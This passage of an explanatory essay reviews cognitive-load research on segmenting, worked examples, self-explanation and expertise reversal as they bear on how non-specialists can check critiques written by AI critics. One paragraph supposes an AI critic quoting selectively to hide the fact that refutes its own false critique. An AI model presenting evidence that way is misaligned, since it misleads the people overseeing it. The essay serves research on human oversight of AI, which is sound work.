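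The blank-screen result doesn't settle the matter, because readers may have used the 15 seconds to finish connecting ideas or, as Foroughi and colleagues acknowledge, to make a mental bookmark that helped them resume. Delaney later conceded that the theory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes underspecified, which makes it hard to refute. Evidence from other kinds of memory task is mixed. Pougeon and colleagues (2026) found that when another task takes up nearly all of people's attention, what they still remember comes mainly from long-term memory. But people forgot much faster during that task than in a delay afterwards, which the researchers think counts against the idea that people simply move items into long-term memory when their attention switches.

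Studies of other texts have had mixed results on whether interruptions harm comprehension. In *Effects of interruption on eye movements and comprehension during reading on digital devices*, Chevet, Baccino and colleagues (2022) tested 35 people on texts of about a thousand words about how beer, cheese, coffee and maple syrup are made. The readers knew almost nothing about these subjects. Some questions required them to combine facts from the paragraphs before and after an interruption, and they could not turn back to the earlier paragraph. The interruptions had no significant effect, but a study this small could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

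The difference may lie in how much information a reader must combine. Chevet and colleagues' harder questions joined two facts, such as which stages of malting come before and after germination. They suggest that another study found no harm for a similar reason, since each inference needed only one piece of information from the text, whereas Foroughi's questions needed several. If that is right, an interruption does the most damage while the reader is still putting several ideas together. It would therefore harm an evaluator more at step 5 of the drug critique than just after checking the starting date in step 2.

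Reading speed also matters. Foroughi and colleagues describe experiments from 2006 in which interruptions did no harm until the experimenters made people read very fast. Even simple recognition then suffered, perhaps because readers hadn't had time to store what they read. An evaluator who rushes through a long critique may therefore lose the benefit of long-term working memory, even in a familiar subject.

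### Speech, animation and re-reading

The transient information effect is the finding that people learn less from an explanation that disappears as it is given, such as speech, than from the same explanation in a form that stays in front of them. A listener who misses the third step of an argument has to reconstruct it while listening to the fourth. Animation has the same drawback unless the viewer can pause or replay it, because each frame replaces the one before.

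*Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information* reports experiments in which people learned to interpret a contour map from either spoken or written explanations. Short explanations of a diagram often work better in speech, because the learner can look at the diagram while listening. But when the explanations were long, people did better with the written version. In the first experiment, even the shorter spoken version had no advantage, and speech worked better only after the researchers shortened it further. These results are about learning, but an evaluator listening to a long critique would have the same difficulty remembering words they can no longer hear.

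Readers use the chance to look back. Chevet and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that people interrupted mid-paragraph looked again at the part they had already read. The number of times their eyes rested on the sentences before the interrupted one rose from 0.02 to 0.07 per character. The people who understood the texts best also looked more at these parts, whether or not they had been interrupted. This doesn't prove that re-reading improved their understanding, since careful readers may simply re-read more.

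Rereading can bring back a forgotten idea, but it can't increase the number of ideas a reader can relate at once. Halford's participants failed on problems with five interacting variables even with the graphs in front of them. An evaluator who goes back to step 1 of the drug critique for the labelling rule may forget the death rates, then forget the rule again while rereading the rates.

The way out of this loop is to hold less in mind at once, for example by writing down one group's death rate before turning to the other group. This helps only if the argument can be divided this way and the evaluator can see where to divide it.

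### Length and simultaneous relations

Working memory limits how many ideas a reader can relate at once, but it sets no fixed maximum on the total length of a written critique. A single dense paragraph can exceed that limit, while a forty-page critique can stay within it if each step depends on one or two findings that the reader can easily recall or look up.

For evaluators outside their own field, the most directly relevant limit is on how many relations they can consider at once. It constrains them more than it does specialists because they have fewer schemas, so they must handle as separate ideas what a specialist takes in as one. The name "immortal time bias" can remind an epidemiologist of the argument, but it can't do that for someone who has never met the term.

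Long critiques are still harder for these evaluators to absorb. The students who read about unfamiliar subjects remembered about half as much as those who read about familiar ones, so a newcomer to a field will probably remember less of a long critique and spend more time rereading it. They can reread until they run out of time or get tired, but they have to know that they've missed something.

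## Presenting a critique in segments

An evaluator who is new to a subject may not see where to divide a long argument, but the critic can divide it for them. Segmenting means presenting an explanation in separate parts. Researchers have tested it mainly on students watching animations, and it usually helps them. The benefit may be smaller for a written critique, because a reader can already stop and look back at any point.

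### Pauses and boundaries

*A Theoretical Analysis of How Segmentation of Dynamic Visualizations Optimizes Students' Learning* (Spanjers, van Gog and van Merriënboer, 2010) offers two explanations of why segmenting helps, and both may be right.

One explanation for why segments help is that pauses give people time to finish processing one part before the next begins. In the model of working memory that Spanjers and colleagues adopt, attention can serve only one activity at a time, so a viewer has to keep switching between holding on to earlier information and making sense of new information. An animation that runs without a break may leave too little time for both. They doubt that adding the same amount of time at the end would help, since the overload would already have happened.

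The other explanation is that breaks show how the material is organised. Even without breaks, people divide what they watch into events by predicting what will happen next and noticing when their predictions start to fail. In a video of a doctor putting a patient's leg in plaster, for example, viewers can predict that the doctor will keep winding cotton around the leg until it is covered. What comes next is harder to predict, so they sense that one step has ended. People remember more about these boundaries than about what lies between them. Putting breaks where the steps end therefore shows the structure to viewers who might not find it themselves.

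To separate the two explanations, Spanjers, van Gog and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the segmentation effect in learning from animations*, gave 161 secondary-school students one of four versions of animations about probability. One version ran continuously, one paused between parts, one briefly darkened the screen between parts without pausing, and one had both pauses and darkening. The results suggested that pauses and visual cues both contribute to the segmentation effect, though in different ways.

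Extra study time doesn't seem to be the only reason segmenting helps. In a 2007 experiment that Spanjers and colleagues describe, every child spent ten minutes on a lesson about day and night, repeating it if necessary. Children who watched a segmented animation did better on difficult questions than those who watched a continuous one. So did children who had a pause button, although most of them never pressed it. Pauses and marked boundaries don't easily explain that last result, because children who didn't use the button got neither.

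### How large the benefit is

A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 56 investigations of segmenting, with 88 comparisons between segmented and continuous lessons. Segmenting improved retention (remembering the lesson's content) and transfer (using that content to answer new questions). Both effects were small to medium, which by convention means effect sizes of about 0.2 to 0.5. Segmenting also reduced cognitive load and lengthened study time.

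The meta-analysis gives three possible reasons for the benefit. The designer's divisions may help students organise the material, the breaks may give them more time, or students may gain from setting their own pace. The benefits also appeared when the program advanced automatically, so control over the pace can't be the only reason. Extra time is harder to rule out across the whole set of studies, because students generally spent longer on the segmented lessons. If segments also take an evaluator longer, the evaluator may get through fewer critiques in a session.

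It isn't clear who gains most from segmenting. In the meta-analysis, it improved retention more for students who already knew a lot about the subject than for those who knew little or nothing. In an experiment by Spanjers, Wouters and colleagues (2011), however, students with less prior knowledge did equally well on a test after segmented and continuous animations but needed less mental effort for the segmented ones. Students with more prior knowledge got no such advantage.

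Much of this research used narrated animations, which disappear as they play. Mayer, Howarth and colleagues (2017), in *Applying the segmenting principle to online geography slideshow lessons*, tested something closer to a written critique. They gave 196 students a twelve-slide lesson on mapping software, with printed text beside still pictures. The lesson worked through one long problem, finding the parking lots within a certain distance of a dormitory. Some students saw each full slide at once, while others pressed a key to add one step at a time, with the earlier steps still on the screen. All the students worked at their own pace. Half of each group also heard the text read aloud, which made no significant difference to scores.

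Students who saw one step at a time averaged 1.72 out of six on a transfer test, compared with 1.40 for the others (d = 0.34). They also spent about a minute longer on the lesson (584 seconds compared with 524), but the effect was nearly as large after adjusting for time (d = 0.31). Both effects are less than half the median of 0.79 that an earlier review found in ten comparisons, most of them with animation or video. Mayer and colleagues also cite two studies in which segmenting helped much less with printed words than with spoken ones. A modest benefit for written critiques is therefore plausible, but both groups averaged less than a third of the available marks, so neither came close to mastering the lesson.

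Readers of a written critique can pause whenever they like, but they may still need help seeing where one part of the argument ends. Where the critic places the breaks therefore probably matters more than the pauses they provide.

### Where to divide the argument

Breaks in the wrong place can do harm. Castro-Alonso and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which people watched episodes of a television miniseries with commercial breaks. People remembered the plot less well when the breaks interrupted a major idea, but not when they fell between ideas. Pausing a narrated lesson mid-sentence has also proved ineffective, even though it stops the flow of information.

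The six-step critique of the drug study divides naturally into three segments, each of which answers a question.

| Segment | Steps | Question the evaluator can settle before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | Could a patient who died before day 30 count as "treated"? |
| 2 | 4–5 | Do the 200 early deaths explain the reported rates of 25% and 50%? |
| 3 | 6 | Does the difference disappear when counting starts at day 30? |

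The first segment keeps together the two facts that step 3 depends on, so the evaluator can carry a single conclusion into the next segment. The second segment is still the hardest because step 5 needs as many figures as it did before the critique was divided, so the critic should still write out the sums there.

A worse division would put each step on its own screen and remove the one before. Step 5 would then appear alone: "This produces the reported rates of 25% and 50%." The step claims that the early deaths produce those rates, and to test that claim the evaluator needs step 4 and the size of each group. With step 4 gone, the evaluator could approve step 5 after checking only that the study reports the two rates, which nobody disputes.

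The mistake would be serious with the sound study described earlier, which reports the same two rates but includes no early deaths. An evaluator could approve step 5 there too, although the critique would be false. Separating steps that make sense only together can therefore slow the evaluator down and also leave them with a statement that is easy to confirm but doesn't settle the verdict.

More segments are not always better. Spanjers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched videos of everyday tasks, such as setting up a tent, and marked the boundaries between events. Those told to mark small events were later worse at ordering pictures from the videos than those told to mark large ones. In other studies, people who divided a video more finely remembered more of the separate events. If reading an argument works similarly, very short segments might help an evaluator remember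 the steps but make it harder to see how one leads to another.

### Teaching the parts before the relations

Some arguments cannot be divided cleanly because too many of their parts depend on one another. Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, tried presenting such material in two stages. Students first studied the elements in isolation, then studied the full explanation, including how the elements interact. A control group saw the full explanation both times, so a second look alone could not account for any advantage of the two-stage method.

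Across four experiments, Pollock and colleagues found that the isolated-then-interacting method worked better for certain groups of learners. In this line of research, it has helped novices with complex material, while students who knew more about the subject did no better with it than with the full explanation. One drawback, which the researchers anticipated, is that students may understand less after the first phase than they would have from a full explanation, because they haven't yet seen how the parts fit together.

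For the drug study, the critic could begin with a list of facts and leave the argument for later:

- The study labels a patient "treated" if they ever took the drug.
- Doctors first gave the drug on day 30.
- Of the 1,000 patients, 200 died before day 30.
- The treated group had 400 patients, of whom 100 died.
- The untreated group had 600 patients, of whom 300 died.

The evaluator can check these against the study in any order, without holding one in mind while checking the next. The critic would then present the three segments, which explain why all the early deaths fall in the untreated group and how that affects the rates.

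The list draws attention to the 600 untreated patients before the argument depends on them. It would also expose the false critique of the sound study at the start, since an evaluator who checked would find no deaths before counting began. But a list of true facts can give an unwarranted impression that the critique is right. An evaluator who has confirmed all five facts still has to judge whether the conclusion follows from them. Pollock and colleagues measured how well students learned, so their experiments can't show how often people would make this mistake.

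### Keeping the critique beside the work

To check the facts in a critique, the evaluator has to go back to the study. If the critique is in a separate document, repeatedly switching between the two adds extraneous load, an effect cognitive load theorists call split attention.

The evidence for putting related material together is stronger than the evidence for segmenting. The estimate of g = 0.63 mentioned earlier comes from *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, a meta-analysis of 58 comparisons involving 2,426 people. *Multimedia design for learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of existing reviews to compare many ways of improving lessons. Placing related material together was among the changes with moderate to large benefits, and the average benefit across all the changes was 0.38.

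As in the computer lessons described earlier, the benefit depends on how much the reader has to connect. According to Noetel and colleagues, the effect in the older meta-analysis, which gave the estimate of d = 0.72, was 0.78 for complex material with high element interactivity and only 0.28 for simple material with low interactivity. In another series of experiments, Chandler and Sweller found that integrated instructions were no better than separate ones in some subject areas, but that integration was needed again when they organised the material so that no unit made sense alone.

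In the drug critique, placing the study's results table beside step 5 should therefore help more than placing a sentence about the start date beside step 2. The evaluator can look up the date and remember one number, but step 5 requires several figures at once. The critic could also put the study's definition of "treated" beside the first segment so the evaluator can compare it with the paraphrase in step 1.

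These classroom studies assume that the lesson's author has chosen the right text to put beside the picture, but an AI critic may choose the wrong text. A critic attacking the methodologically sound study could quote its definition of "treated" and its death rates but omit that counting starts at day 30. The critique would be easy to read but would leave out the one fact that refutes it. An evaluator needs both the quoted passage beside the claim and an easy way to open the full text around it.

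When related material is presented separately, readers can do some of the work of connecting it. Castro-Alonso and colleagues describe a study in which adults were given a text about the human heart and a separate illustration. Those who traced the connections with a finger did better on later tests of memory and comprehension than those who did not. In other experiments, students learned more when they imagined moving each piece of text to the matching part of the picture. An evaluator could try something similar by marking the same number in the critique and in the study, although the participants in these experiments were not looking for errors.

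### An experiment on checking AI solutions

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured verification directly. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and asked each to check ten solutions to arithmetic word problems. They excluded four who answered unusually fast or slowly, leaving 125.

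The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions that researchers use to test AI systems. Each solution had four to seven steps. Nine of the ten solutions each contained a different kind of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit conversion. The students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the step where it went wrong. They had no time limit and could look back through a solution until they submitted their answer.

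Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. The first was ordinary text with all the steps on the page. The second showed the text one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back. The third presented the solution as pseudo-code, which looks like a simple computer program, with one line for each operation. The fourth was a graph that showed quantities as boxes linked by operations.

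| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One-step-at-a-time text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students using each of the three interactive formats gave significantly more correct verdicts than students using plain text, and were significantly better at finding the faulty step. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from each other in verdicts, so the study doesn't show that a graph is better than text shown in steps. No interactive format differed significantly from plain text in time taken. The paper reports exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The separate comparisons between formats are more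 informative, but somebody should check them against the original data.

The percentages are hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were faulty. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group, so a format could raise the score just by making students more suspicious. Evaluators of AI critiques need to recognise sound work as well as faulty work, and the experiment measured that poorly because each student saw only one correct solution.

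The results for faulty steps are more convincing, because a student who assumed every solution was wrong would still have had to guess which of at least four steps contained the error. On this measure, the gap between plain text and the graph widened from 12 percentage points to 19. The interactive formats evidently helped students find errors, regardless of their effect on judgements of correct solutions.

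It is much less clear that segmenting caused the improvement. All three interactive formats placed the problem in a panel beside the solution, added a short summary of the important numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. The side panel reduces split attention, and Noetel and colleagues found that visual cues, such as colour, also have moderate to large benefits for learning. Either change might have produced much of the improvement without segmenting.

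A comparison within the experiment is consistent with this. The pseudo-code format did not show one step at a time, yet students who used it gave about as many correct verdicts as those who saw the text in steps. Among students who saw one step at a time, 82% of those with text and 97% of those with the graph rated this feature neutral or positive, but their ratings don't show that it improved their verdicts. To test that, researchers would have to change only whether the steps appear together, keep the colours, summary and layout the same, and use roughly equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions.

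The task also differed from judging a critique because the students looked for errors themselves, while an evaluator starts with a claim that a particular flaw exists. The problems were school arithmetic, so undergraduates could check a solution by working out the answer on their own. An evaluator who needs an AI critic usually can't do that and would have to rely more on following the argument.

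## Learning from worked examples of flaws

A well-divided critique is easier to follow, but it doesn't give the evaluator a schema for the flaw, like the one epidemiologists have for immortal time bias. Novices often build schemas by studying worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions. Evaluators might prepare the same way, by studying critiques that experts have confirmed or refuted.

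### Why solved problems help novices

A novice with an unfamiliar problem usually compares their current position with the goal, looks for a step that would bring the two closer, and repeats. This method, called means-ends analysis, is slow and requires the solver to keep many things in mind at once. In *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples*, Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022) explain that a worked example removes the search because it provides the steps. The student can then concentrate on the general pattern, which they will need for the next problem. Cognitive load theorists call this advantage the worked-example effect.

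To measure the effect of worked examples, researchers usually have one group of students alternate between studying solved problems and solving similar ones, while another group only solves problems. Both groups then take the same test, according to The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*. John Sweller and Graham Cooper ran some of the first such experiments in 1985, with students learning algebra. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, after the same amount of study time, students who had studied worked examples solved similar problems in roughly half the time and made a fifth as many errors. But they had no advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied. Sweller and Cooper concluded that people may work out general rules only after considerable practice with a wider range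 of problems.

Later experiments support a more moderate benefit. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of students from primary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48, which would put the average student given worked examples ahead of about 68% of students without them. The examples helped students both when first learning a skill and when practising it, though other research has found the benefit can disappear as students become more expert.

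### Two uses of a critique

A critique resembles a worked example because it spares the evaluator a search. A reader of the drug critique doesn't have to look for a flaw in the study, so they have more mental capacity to follow the argument.

A critique stops resembling a worked example when the evaluator has to reach a verdict. An evaluator who treats an unconfirmed critique as a lesson may learn something false. They also have to search the original work themselves for any fact that would refute the critique.

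A practice critique, whose verdict is already known, is much closer to a real worked example. The evaluator studies it before the session and can safely learn from it. Trainers could make such cases by planting errors in sound work, or take them from published corrections. The three mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error would suit a reader who knows the field.

### A practice case for the drug study

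An invented case about a gym contains the same flaw as the drug study. The gym wants to know whether members with a personal trainer are less likely to quit. It follows 600 new members for a year and first offers trainers on day 60, by which time 100 members have quit. Of the 500 who remain, 200 hire a trainer that day and 300 do not. A fifth of each group quit later. The gym reports that 20% of members with a trainer quit, compared with 40% of those without. The practice critique goes like this:

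1. The gym counted members as "with a trainer" if they ever hired one.
2. Nobody could hire a trainer before day 60, so all 100 members who quit earlier count as "without a trainer".
3. Without them, 60 of the 300 members in that group quit, which is 20%.
4. With them, the figure becomes 160 of 400, which is 40%.
5. The flaw is real. From day 60, members with and without a trainer quit at the same rate.

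A second case should show when the same critique would be wrong. For example, another gym might start counting on day 60 and find the same two percentages.

| | First gym | Second gym |
|---|---|---|
| Counting starts | When members join | On day 60 |
| Quit, with a trainer | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Quit, without a trainer | 160 of 400 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Verdict on the critique | Correct | Wrong |

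By comparing the two gyms, a learner can see that the number of members without a trainer settles the matter, not the percentages. Comparing the first gym with the drug study can show that in both, people could enter one group only by staying in the study long enough, so all the early losses fell in the other group. Someone who studied only the first gym might learn a cruder rule, such as "be suspicious when a treatment starts late", and wrongly accept the critique of the second gym.

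After a few complete cases, the trainer could leave out the last step of the next critique, then the last two, until the evaluator judges a case unaided. Education researchers call this fading. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments comparing a standard computer tutor, which already supported students as they solved problems, with a version that had faded worked examples. In the first, students with faded examples acquired about the same skill and understanding in less time, and in the second they were again more efficient. Worked examples therefore have some advantage even over supported problem solving. For evaluators, the last step to remove should probably be the check that separates the first gym from the second, because they will have to do that check themselves.

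### Correct and erroneous examples

An erroneous example is a worked example with at least one wrong step. Some researchers expect students to learn more from these than from correct examples, because a correct solution is easy to accept without thought. To explain why a step is wrong, a student must consider when the rule behind it applies.

Evidence on whether students learn more from incorrect examples than from correct ones is mixed. Wesenberg and colleagues describe an algebra study in which students who saw several incorrect examples gained a better conceptual understanding than those who saw several correct ones, but other studies found no advantage, and one found a disadvantage. Combining the two kinds looks more promising. Of seven studies that compared a mixture with correct examples alone, six favoured the mixture, especially where researchers explicitly asked students to compare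 the two kinds. Barbieri and colleagues, however, found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that included incorrect ones. That difference may reflect the studies' students, materials or tests, so the direct comparisons are better evidence, though there are only seven.

The order in which people see correct and erroneous examples may have little effect on how well they learn. Wesenberg and colleagues gave 83 university students a slideshow on Vedic mathematics, a set of shortcuts for mental arithmetic. Students saw either the correct or the erroneous example first, and the two examples dealt with either the same problem or different ones. Neither the order nor the choice of problems significantly affected how well students did afterwards. Students who began with the correct example reported less mental load, while those who began with the erroneous one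 judged their own performance more accurately. Both advantages could help an evaluator, since overload and overconfidence can each lead to a wrong verdict, but one small study can't show which order would produce better verdicts.

These experiments only partly resemble critique evaluation. The drug study is an erroneous example, and the critique correctly explains its error. In the critique of the second gym, the critic has made the mistake and the study is sound. Research on erroneous examples mostly concerns faulty solutions to problems, so it offers little direct guidance on how many false critiques to include in training. Including a good number is still useful in practice, because if every practice critique is correct, an evaluator can get every verdict right by always agreeing.

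### Explaining each step to oneself

Self-explanation means working out connections that a text leaves unstated. In a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and her colleagues, undergraduates read chapters on Newtonian mechanics and then solved problems. The successful students, who averaged 82% on the problems, produced more self-explanations than the unsuccessful ones, who averaged 46%. Good students may simply explain more, so researchers later tested whether prompting people to self-explain improves their learning.

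Prompting students to explain material to themselves generally helps them learn. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 effect sizes and found an average benefit of g = 0.55 for students who were prompted. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports that the benefit in that analysis was 0.67 over students who got no extra explanation, but 0.35 over students who got a ready-made one. For worked examples in mathematics, however, Barbieri and colleagues found that adding prompts made the examples less effective. Perhaps the prompts took up capacity that students needed for the example itself, or the students explained badly.

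Training people to explain may work better than only asking them to. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) tested this with mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University. They used slides to train students to identify the main idea in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or their own knowledge. The slides then gave an example and a practice proof.

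In the first experiment, 38 students spent about 20 minutes on the training, while another 38 read about the history of right-angled triangles. All of them then studied a proof that there are infinitely many primes of a particular kind, commented aloud on each line, and answered questions with the proof still in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 marks out of 28 and the others 14.2 (d = 0.95). Being asked to comment can't explain the difference, because both groups were. The trained students gave about twice as many real explanations, 11.5 compared with 5.8, and made fewer remarks like "OK, this makes sense".

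Hodds and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of students reading silently and got usable recordings from 28. Those who had done the training scored 7.56 out of ten on the proof they read afterwards, compared with 5.56 for the others. They also moved their eyes between lines more often, as experienced mathematicians do, although both groups read for about as long. In a third experiment, 107 first-year students worked through a 15-minute booklet during a lecture. The benefit was smaller (d = 0.41), but it was nearly as large when they read a different proof 20 days later (d = 0.35).

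These findings concern how well students understood correct proofs. Hodds and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which undergraduates could not reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones. In one, students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some were willing to accept an argument in which they had found a logical flaw. Hodds and colleagues suspect that many students miss errors because they read carelessly. Their results fit that view, but they didn't ask anyone to find an error.

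Self-explanation should help an evaluator most where a critique leaves out a reason. Step 4 of the drug critique, for example, states that all 200 early deaths count against the untreated group. Paraphrasing this adds nothing, but an evaluator who explains it might say that the study has only two groups, so a patient who cannot be "treated" must be "untreated". The evaluator could then check that specific claim against the study.

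Self-explanation could also mislead evaluators. An evaluator asked to explain why a flaw is real may invent a plausible reason for a false claim. Students' self-explanations are often wrong, and in a biology study that Hodds and colleagues describe, students who produced more false ones understood the text less well. It would be safer to ask the evaluator whether each step of the critique follows and what in the original work would show that it doesn't.

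### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn from an AI system that plays chess better than they do. The system, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength. They searched its internal calculations for ideas that human players might not know, and kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. For each idea, they found positions in which AlphaZero's best plan depended on it. In one position, most players would continue attacking the black king, but AlphaZero withdrew its queen and slowly moved its pieces to the other side of the board.

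Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved a set of puzzles without help. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each player worked on three or four ideas, with about four puzzles per idea in each phase. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

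| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, although the researchers made that comparison when they taught the weaker program. The players may have learned only to expect surprising moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. But the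 counts of ideas on which performance improved, stayed level and got worse imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest.

Even a firmer result would only partly apply to evaluators. Grandmasters already have thousands of schemas for chess, and a few examples may have been enough to extend them. The researchers also kept only the ideas that proved teachable, which removed 97.6% of the candidates, and an evaluator cannot choose flaws that way. Finally, the grandmasters only had to match AlphaZero's move, which they could assume was good, whereas an evaluator has to notice when the AI critic is wrong.

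### Flaws of a new kind

Practice cases should be most useful for flaws that recur, such as immortal time bias. But someone who has learned too narrow a pattern could miss the same flaw when a detail changes. Suppose an employment office compares people who took a training course with people who did not, and the course starts in week eight. Anyone who finds a job sooner counts as untrained, so the flaw makes the course look worse than it is. An evaluator who learned from the gym example that this error makes the treatment look better might miss it. Students in Sweller and Cooper's research had the same difficulty with altered algebra problems, which is a good reason to vary the practice cases.

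A deep flaw in an AI system's work may be unlike any example evaluators have practised on, because it may lie in a step specific to one proof or in an assumption that nobody has questioned. An evaluator who relies on familiar patterns could reject a correct critique because it resembles nothing they have seen, or mistake the new flaw for an old one. Even an evaluator who has practised on a familiar mistake, such as a sign error, would have to work out whether a particular theorem depends on it.

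One session is probably too short to build a schema for an unfamiliar field, but it may be long enough to learn to explain each step and check it against the work. Unlike a schema for immortal time bias, this habit doesn't depend on the kind of flaw. Evaluators could learn it days in advance, since the Loughborough students still benefited after 20 days. To test whether it improves verdicts, researchers would have to train some evaluators and not others, then give both groups critiques that allege unfamiliar flaws, about half of them wrongly.

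## Why the same explanation helps novices and hinders experts

An evaluator who already has a schema for a flaw needs less explanation than one who is still building it. An epidemiologist may recognise immortal time bias from the first two steps of the drug critique, while a newcomer needs all six. The other four steps could hinder the epidemiologist. In many experiments with students, guidance that helped novices made more knowledgeable students do worse. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

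### Why extra help can do harm

*The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* explains part of this. An expert holds as one chunk what a novice holds as several ideas, so the same page has fewer interacting elements for the expert, and better presentation makes little difference. An epidemiologist therefore needs little help with step 5 of the drug critique.

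Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, argues that an unnecessary explanation can hinder experts as well as fail to help them. Even readers with capacity to spare have to relate the explanation to what they already know and reconcile the two. An epidemiologist who reads step 3, for example, has to work out whether it restates a familiar point or adds a new claim.

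The expertise reversal effect grew out of an older finding, the redundancy effect. People often learn less when a lesson gives the same information twice, for instance in a self-explanatory diagram and in text that repeats it, because they process both and try to connect them. In the expertise reversal effect, one of the two copies is already in the reader's memory, so a sentence that one evaluator needs can be redundant for another who knows the material.

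Some of the first evidence came from a study in which researchers trained technical apprentices intensively over a series of sessions. At first the apprentices learned more from diagrams with explanatory text than from diagrams alone, but after the training the diagrams alone worked better. The same apprentices had gone from novices to fairly skilled workers, so a difference in talent between two groups can't explain the reversal. In a later experiment, students studied solutions that gave a reason for every step. After two practice sessions, students who switched to solutions without the reasons did better than those who continued to get the reasons.

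The reversal is not always complete. If one group knows only slightly more than another, guidance may just help it less, and harm tends to appear when the gap is wider. But Kalyuga counts anyone fluent in a particular kind of task as an expert, so even a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. By that standard, an evaluator might become an expert in immortal time bias after a few practice cases.

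### How strong the reversal is

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect in 2025. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, they combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People who knew little about a subject learned more with a high level of support than with a low one (d = 0.505), while people who knew a lot learned less with high support (d = −0.428).

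If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support outscored about 69% of novices with low support, while the average knowledgeable learner with high support outscored only about 33% of those with low support. This reversal was weaker in languages and the humanities. It was stronger in older students and strongest in higher education, which suggests it could matter for adult evaluators.

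These figures are best treated as approximate. Learning and the Brain gives no margin of error for them and doesn't discuss publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than studies that find no effect. "Support" also covers many teaching methods, so neither figure estimates the effect of a critic adding three sentences to an argument.

### Shakespeare with notes

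Researchers in Australia tested the effect using the speech from *Othello* in which Othello considers killing his wife. They put a simple modern English version under each line and explained the metaphors. Twenty Year 10 students at a Sydney school, none of whom knew the play, had seven minutes to read the speech with or without these notes. They rated how difficult it was and then answered questions about details in a line or two and about the whole speech.

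The researchers repeated the experiment with 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who were working on *Othello* or had just done so. They then gave 20 other students a speech from *Romeo and Juliet*. The published statistics imply the following average differences between readers with and without notes.

| Readers | Questions about details | Questions about the whole passage | Difficulty rating (1 to 9) |
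|---|---|---|---|
| Students, *Othello* | 2.3 marks higher out of 10 | 2.0 marks higher out of 12 | 1.7 points lower |
| Experts, *Othello* | 2.4 marks lower out of 10 | 4.6 marks lower out of 12 | 4.8 points higher |
| Students, *Romeo and Juliet* | 1.9 marks higher out of 13 | 1.8 marks higher out of 16 | 2.6 points lower |

On questions about the whole passage, the notes lowered the experts' marks by more than twice as much as they raised the marks of students who read the same speech. The experts' loss is equivalent to a d of about 2.9, so large that overload seems unlikely to be the only cause. One expert with notes said they probably knew the speech by heart, and seven minutes with a simplified version would be unlikely to make someone forget it. The notes may have led some experts to give simpler answers, or annoyed them so much that they made less effort.

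The experts' comments afterwards do support Kalyuga's explanation. Seven of the eleven who had notes described checking them against their own understanding. One kept asking, "is that the interpretation that I would offer?", and noticed that this drew attention away from the next line. Seven also said that the notes interrupted them, and only one found them useful. The notes were hard to ignore because the researchers had deliberately placed them within the speech. This layout saves novices from splitting their attention, but it makes it hard for experts to skip what they already know.

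### Making experts in the laboratory

Shakespearean actors differ from schoolchildren in much more than their knowledge of *Othello*. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers in another experiment gave 93 students an introduction to statistics and made "experts" of a randomly chosen half by adding examples and illustrations to help them understand it better. The students then watched a computer program analyse data, with or without explanations of points such as what a regression coefficient means.

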